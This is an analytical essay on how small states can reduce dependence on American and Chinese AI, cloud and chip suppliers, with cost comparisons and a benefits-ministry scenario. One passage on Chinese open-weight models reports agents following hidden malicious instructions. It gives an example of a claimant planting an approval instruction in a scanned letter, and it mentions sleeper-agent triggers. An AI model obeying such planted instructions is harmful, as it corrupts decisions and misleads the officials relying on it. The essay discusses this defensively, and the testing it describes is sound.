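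Denmark faced pressure from the United States, an ally that also supplied much of its technology. Denmark runs a large part of its public administration on American software and flies American F-35 fighter jets. In December 2025, its military intelligence service wrote that the United States was using economic power to enforce its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies.

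The dispute was about Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom where the United States has a space base. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that would last until the United States could buy the island. He dropped the plan four days later, after talks with NATO's secretary general.

These threats concerned trade and territory, but they gave Danish officials good reason to wonder what else Washington might use as leverage. The June order gave them another reason. Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, concluded that AI was a geopolitical tool that Danes did not own, rather than a product they bought (Computerworld's *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model* (2026)).

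Sprague (2026), in *Strong Because Weak*, argues that Greenland's weakness can give it influence. She borrows the idea from a West German intelligence chief of the 1980s, who said, "We are strong because we are weak." West Germany depended on its allies for protection, but they could not defend Western Europe without it, so they had to consider its wishes. Greenland has only about 56,000 people and relies heavily on Danish money. Yet NATO needs the island to defend the Arctic, and Greenland's value to others depends on stable access and accepted legal arrangements, which a seizure would damage.

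The comparison is seriously flawed because the Soviet Union threatened West Germany while the United States protected it, whereas in January 2026 the United States was both threatening and protecting Greenland. Being indispensable can also make a place a target, as Trump's interest in the island shows. Greenland has little left to withhold, because a 1951 agreement already gives the United States extensive military rights there. That agreement is perhaps a better argument against a takeover than Greenland's weakness is, since the United States can get most of what it needs without one.

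Before Trump retreated over Greenland, the EU was considering tariffs on 93 billion euros' worth of American goods, the European Parliament had stopped work on the trade deal, and share prices had fallen. Any of these could have influenced him more than Greenland's own position did. A small country without a large bloc behind it should be cautious about expecting the same result.

### The same test for Chinese suppliers

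A government worried about depending on the United States may consider buying from China instead. It should ask the same questions about China: what Chinese law allows, how the state has used its power before, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Chinese suppliers offer less legal protection than American ones. Chinese companies must support state intelligence work, and rules from 2021 also require them to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese state may therefore learn of a weakness in a foreign government's equipment before that government can repair it. American companies have no general duty of this kind, although Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell Washington first about the cryptographic weaknesses they found. An American company or its customers can also challenge an order in an independent court, as Legion LegalTech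 did.

One case of Chinese pressure resembles successful coercion. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move technology and production abroad. China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factory. The chips were simple and cheap, but European carmakers could not replace them quickly and warned that they might have to stop production. In November, after China had begun to allow deliveries again, the Dutch government suspended its order and called this a gesture of goodwill.

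In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the allegation, and the African Union's leadership publicly dismissed it. Le Monde relied on unnamed sources, so the evidence is weaker than it is for Crypto AG.

Chinese suppliers' biggest advantage is price, and Reiners thinks Europeans may find their open-weight models irresistible. By Hirschman's reasoning, however, a low price also leaves the customer more exposed to the supplier. This applies more to Chinese cloud services and network equipment than to a model the customer has already downloaded.

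Many countries will end up relying on the United States and China. Osmonbekov (2026) describes the G7 members as dependent on American AI and Chinese energy supply chains. Both dependencies affected European chipmakers in June 2026. As the EU joined Pax Silica, SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reported that China was tightening export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that the industry needs.

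## Ways to reduce exposure and what they cost

A country that cannot get a promise of access can still prepare to lose it. Under Premise 5, dependent countries should reduce their exposure. The possible measures range from changing passwords to training a national AI model. They address different dangers, and some cost far more than others.

In *Teknologi-stacken er det nye maktkartet* (2026), Berrefjord, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, suggests that a small state such as Norway aim for "digital autonomy", the ability to live with the consequences of saying yes or no to a technology.

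The table compares six measures against three dangers: an attack from outside, a cut-off, and exploitation by the supplier, for instance to obtain data.

| Measure | Attack from outside | Cut-off | Exploitation by the supplier | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security and backups | Helps most | Helps a little, if the customer holds its own data | Little effect | Updates, security tools |
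| A list of services that must not fail, with tested fallbacks | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little effect | Depends on the fallback |
| A second supplier in another jurisdiction | Helps if attackers hit only one | Helps if the second can take over | May give a second government access to data | The second service, chips |
| An open-weight model on the country's own machines | Little effect | Helps | Keeps requests private, but the model may have hidden faults | Chips, new versions |
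| A national or shared data centre | Depends on who runs it | Helps if a cloud company withdraws | Keeps data away from the cloud company | Chips, spare parts, software |
| A national or regional AI model | Little effect | Helps if foreign developers stop publishing models | Lowers the risk of planted faults | Chips, some of the expertise |

### Repairs and backups

Some of the best-known attacks exploited mistakes that were easy to correct. Controllers at Polish wind farms had factory-set passwords, and some of Moldova's online services did not require a login. An engineer can change a password in minutes, but finding every device that needs a new one takes much longer.

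Backups limit the damage when prevention fails, but only if the attack cannot reach them too. NotPetya destroyed all but one copy of the directory that controlled logins on Maersk's network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it before NotPetya reached it. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network.

Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei) reports in *Cyber threats* that protective measures have so far kept constant cyberattacks from having a major impact. It still considers a successful and serious attack likely within two years. The office is judging its own government's defences, but its assessment gives a realistic idea of what ordinary security can achieve.

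Most of the cost is staff. Cyprus already requires an early warning within six hours of an incident and a fuller report within 72, but Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) describes a report urging the country to ensure its institutions can respond effectively. Employing people who know how to act on a warning costs a government far more than writing a deadline into law. The 25 million dollars the United States promised Costa Rica after the 2022 attacks came to about 5 dollars per inhabitant.

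In a cut-off, ordinary security and backups help mainly by leaving the customer with a usable copy of its own data.

### Estonia's "minimum viable state"

The June 2026 paper by Raieste and colleagues proposes six policies for a country that faces a much stronger opponent:

1. Choose the functions that must not fail, which the paper calls the "minimum viable state", and practise a fallback for each.
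2. Protect the services that prove who people are and whether records are genuine, such as digital identity, signatures and registers. Run alternatives side by side, so that one failure doesn't stop them all.
3. Set security rules that no regulated organisation can skip, check the most important systems through independent audits, and let the regulator suspend an unsafe one.
4. Give defenders legal authority in advance to contain an attack within hours, and keep an up-to-date map of the country's digital systems.
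5. Train reservists, students and ordinary citizens as well as professionals, and share rare specialists with allies.
6. Tell the public about serious incidents within 24 hours.

Raieste and colleagues state in their author list that two of the ten authors, Andres Raieste and Priit Liivak, work for Nortal. Nortal is a technology contractor that sells to governments, so some of the recommendations, such as replacing old government systems on a published timetable, would create work for companies like it. The other authors include senior officials, bank employees and a professor, and the advice may still be sound. But the paper does not estimate what the policies would cost, and an estimate would help readers judge the advice.

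The first policy matters most for digital dependence. A function belongs in the minimum viable state only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or the settlement of payments. Population registers, control of the electricity grid and emergency phone lines qualify. Services that the country can accept in reduced form for hours or days, such as taxes and benefits, belong in a second tier, even if they are politically important.

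The government then decides who will supply each top-tier function. It can run the function itself, regulate a domestic company, share the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially under a contract that lets it inspect the supplier and leave. It may use foreign suppliers, but for every function it must record what the function depends on, where the supplier is based and what will replace that supplier.

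Even domestically owned infrastructure needs a fallback. The Norwegian state owns most of Telenor, the country's largest phone company. Berrefjord recalls that in October 2026 an update, not an attack, disabled Telenor's core network for a couple of hours. Trains stopped, and people could not always reach the emergency services.

Raieste and colleagues argue that an untested fallback can't be relied on. Their best example is from 2017, when a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon forced the Estonian government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. Public services kept working because Estonians had other ways to prove their identity online.

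Estonia has not yet met its own standard. *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026) reports that only 13 of the country's 122 critical information systems could run from abroad by June, according to its auditor general. The other 109 may still have a second site at home, since running from abroad is only one kind of fallback and matters most in an invasion. But Estonia opened its data embassy in Luxembourg years ago, and if it is still this far behind, most countries probably need much longer than their plans assume.

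### A benefits ministry loses its AI model

A hypothetical ministry receives 1,000 new benefit claims every working day. A hosted foreign model reads the documents and drafts decisions, and 50 caseworkers check 20 drafts each per day. Without the model, each caseworker could decide only 6 claims a day. The supplier's government then orders the supplier to stop serving the country. People who already receive benefits still get their money, because a separate system pays them.

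In one version, the ministry has a contingency plan that nobody has tried. On the first day, managers try to find out whether this is an ordinary outage, and staff decide no claims. Many caseworkers joined after the ministry introduced the model and have never assessed a whole claim themselves. On the third day, they start deciding 300 claims a day by hand. By the end of the first week, they have decided 900 claims, and 4,100 are waiting.

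The ministry chooses another model in the second week, but then has to connect it to its records, test it on old claims and convince a regulator that it is accurate and fair. The replacement is ready after 60 working days, near the end of the third month, when 42,600 claims are waiting. The new model only restores the old pace of 1,000 a day, which is just enough to keep up with new claims. If overtime raises the pace to 1,200, clearing the backlog takes another 213 working days, or about ten months.

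In the other version, the ministry keeps an open-weight model on its own servers. It has used this model for 50 claims a day all year, so the staff know its usual mistakes and the regulator has already approved it. The model is weaker, and each caseworker can check only 16 of its drafts a day. On the first day, caseworkers decide 300 claims by hand while engineers switch the system over. From the second day, they decide 800 a day. The ministry has also retrained 15 former caseworkers every year for this purpose, and they return in the second week. The staff can then decide 1,040 claims a day, and they clear the backlog in the ninth week.

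| End of | Claims waiting, untested plan | Claims waiting, tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 700 |
| First week | 4,100 | 1,500 |
| Third month | 42,600 | 0 |

The former caseworkers account for only a small part of the difference. Without a model, they would decide 90 claims a day and reduce the backlog of 42,600 by about 5,000. The fallback helps mainly because the ministry did the testing in advance, which shortens the adjustment period in the vulnerability section's cost formula from 60 days to one.

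The fallback also costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. If it costs 500,000 euros a year and the chance of a long cut-off is 2 percent a year, the ministry spends an average of 25 million euros per cut-off, or almost 590 euros for each of the 42,600 claims. Some governments would consider that too much. But the fallback also helps if the provider goes bankrupt or retires the model at short notice. If the chance of a long interruption from any of these causes is 10 percent a year, the cost falls to about 120 euros per claim.

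The result also depends on who owns the software around the model. Raieste and colleagues argue that the strategic asset in advanced AI is the systems built around a model, rather than the model. A ministry that owns the connection between its records and the model can switch to a different model. If the provider owns that connection too, a spare model on the ministry's own servers is of little immediate use.

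### A second supplier in another country

Keeping a second supplier ready to take over from the first is expensive, because the customer has to pay both and keep testing the switchover. Many organisations instead replace the American supplier, which costs less in the long run but still leaves them with a single supplier.

Schleswig-Holstein, a German state of about 3 million people, has gone further than most governments in replacing foreign software. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs. The state government expected to save more than 15 million euros a year in licence fees and planned to spend a one-off 9 million euros in 2026. Court staff complained of email problems. Still, the figures suggest that replacing ordinary office software can pay for itself quickly, at least for a government with competent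 local suppliers.

Large companies tend to move more cautiously. Airbus is moving some key applications from Amazon to the French company Scaleway, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). A government can also prevent a new dependence. IO+ reports that the Dutch economics ministry blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which manages infrastructure for DigiD, the national login system. Blocking the sale cost taxpayers very little, although Solvinity's owners lost a buyer.

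Scaleway is a French company, so Morocco or Moldova would still depend on a foreign supplier if they used it. European cloud companies buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so a long American export ban would eventually affect them too.

### Open-weight models and the choice of a Chinese one

Running an open-weight model on its own servers protects the ministry from a cut-off and keeps claimants' records away from the provider. Most governments can afford the hardware for a mid-sized model. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100, so Kimi K3 would need more than one.

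A lag of a few months behind the best closed models, like the one AISI measured in cybersecurity, would matter little for a model that reads benefit claims.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes many governments uneasy about using them. A copy running on a server with no internet connection cannot send records to China, but a ministry using it still has to worry about how the model behaves.

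In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. If a benefits office used such an agent to review claims, a claimant could send a scanned letter with a hidden instruction to recommend approval, and a caseworker might not notice it.

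CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it is not a neutral judge. Its result also concerns a model from 2025, and later Chinese models may resist hidden instructions better. A ministry can check this itself by placing such instructions in test claims. Rare triggers, like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, are much harder to find.

Using Chinese models may also harm a government's relations with American suppliers. It might attract the kind of suspicion that reportedly led to SK Telecom losing access to Mythos.

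European models could let governments avoid part of this choice. *Mistral Large 4* (ten Houten, 2026) describes the French company Mistral's model, launched on 6 October, as Europe's most powerful open model. The Next Web reported later that month that Mistral had released the model's weights and that it has a trillion parameters. A government that can accept somewhat weaker performance could use it with fewer political worries.

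A well-tested Chinese model on an isolated server is a reasonable fallback for drafting benefit decisions that a person checks. It is a poor choice for writing the software that controls a power grid, because a hidden fault could do great damage. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned some political topics.

### Data centres at home

Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which opened in October 2024, cost about 700 million kroner, or 94 million euros. Most of the money came from a private foundation linked to the drug company Novo Nordisk. Gefion gives Danish researchers and companies computing power that no foreign cloud provider can withdraw. But it runs on 1,528 Nvidia chips, and Denmark will need the US government's cooperation to replace them.

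Countries can also share the cost. The EU and Germany are each paying half of the budget for JUPITER, the supercomputer in Germany that Canadian researchers are to use. The budget is about 500 million euros, including several years of operation. Sharing is the only realistic way for most small countries to use a machine of this size. But these machines mainly serve research, and a ministry that needed one in a crisis would have to compete with other users and governments.

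Moving services into a national data centre can also create a single point of failure. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took 709 public systems offline, and most were still down two weeks later. The fire also destroyed the only copy of 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. This happened even though South Korea had full control of the building and has far more money and engineers than most countries. A smaller country with only one centre would face the same danger, as well as the risk of missile strikes, which led Ukraine to move data abroad.

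### National and regional AI models

The Portuguese government budgeted 5.5 million euros for Amália, one of the cheaper national AI projects (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Such a model can be worth having for its command of the language, since foreign developers train mostly on English and, for Portuguese, on Brazilian text, which is much more plentiful.

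Regional projects have more money but are slow. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European research organisations and companies, started work in February 2025 with 37.4 million euros. It released its first model, Prelude 9B, in December 2026, according to Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026). Prelude has 9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 300 times as large. The developers intend Prelude to be the first in a series, and they emphasise openness and independence more than performance.

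Switzerland's Apertus model is a better measure of the performance gap. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. On the developers' own set of basic language tests, the larger version averaged 67.5 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and 69.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. So a wealthy country with one of Europe's best supercomputers produced a model about a year behind the open models that anyone could download. Basic tests probably understate the gap on harder tasks such as programming.

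A national model gives a country little extra protection against a cut-off if it has already downloaded a foreign open-weight model. It would become more useful if American, Chinese and French developers all stopped publishing their weights. Training a national model also teaches local researchers how models work, which helps them test foreign ones. These benefits may justify spending a few million euros, but keeping up with the leading companies would cost far more.

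### The military warning and other objections

The most serious objection to replacing American technology is that it could make a country easier to attack. In September 2026, European defence officials and executives criticised the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require the most sensitive public systems to use only European technology. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised a Financial Times report, these critics estimated that the United States was 8 to 10 years ahead in cloud and AI platforms for defence, and one official said that countries kept buying American technology because they would be less safe without it.

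Computerworld's *Europæiske militærfolk advarer mod digital suverænitet* (2026) summarises the fear that armed forces using only local products may end up with inferior systems that are open to cyberattack. NATO's James Appathurai added that allies must be able to exchange large amounts of data quickly on a digital battlefield. A country with its own incompatible system could be harder to help.

The warning is convincing for fighter jets and shared military networks. It is less convincing for a benefits office, which does not need a defence platform and could use an open-weight model that is only months behind. The estimate of 8 to 10 years also comes from unnamed sources, who gave no public measurements to support it. Domestic software can have dangerous flaws, as Moldova found, but the break-ins examined earlier do not show whether foreign or domestic products are riskier.

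Supporters of the Commission's plan reply that European suppliers will never catch up unless governments buy from them. They may be right, but today's users would have to accept weaker products in the hope of better ones later. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, took a more practical position, saying that Europe did not need to own every part of its AI infrastructure but had to make sure nobody could switch off a critical one. A tested fallback can meet that standard even if the main system remains American.

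Opponents have not stopped the proposal. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Euronews, 2026) described the first reactions in June, and *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reported in November that members of the European Parliament wanted to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. InternetUA's summary places the strongest resistance in eastern and northern Europe, which is understandable because those countries are closest to Russia and rely most on American military help.

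Staff and scale are a harder problem for small countries. *Dependencies that once delivered efficiency must now be treated as potential business* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the research company Gartner expects every country to adopt digital sovereignty as a principle by 2030, but that analysts warn giving up foreign technology may not be feasible. A country of 2 million people may have only a few engineers who can test an AI model for hidden instructions, and private companies can usually pay them more than a ministry.

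Cooperation can make up for some of this. *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed on 6 November to reduce their countries' dependence on a few technology suppliers. The countries could, for example, test models together and publish the results. Specialising also helps. *Small State, Digital Giant*, a study by Huismans, Lucas and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, points to the advantages Estonia gained by concentrating on a few military niches, such as uncrewed ground vehicles. But both approaches require neighbours a small country can trust, and Moldova has fewer of those than Estonia.

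The 5.5 million euros for Amália could instead have employed 30 security engineers at 60,000 euros a year for three years. Defenders of national models can answer that the money comes from research or recovery funds and would never have gone to security. That is often true of a single budget, but a government still decides how much money each budget gets.

Moldova would gain more from requiring a login for every public service than from building a Moldovan language model. Backups and tested fallbacks are worth paying for even if a government is sure that Washington will never cut it off, because they also help after a fire, a bad update or a criminal attack. A national data centre or AI model is harder to justify unless the government seriously fears a long cut-off.
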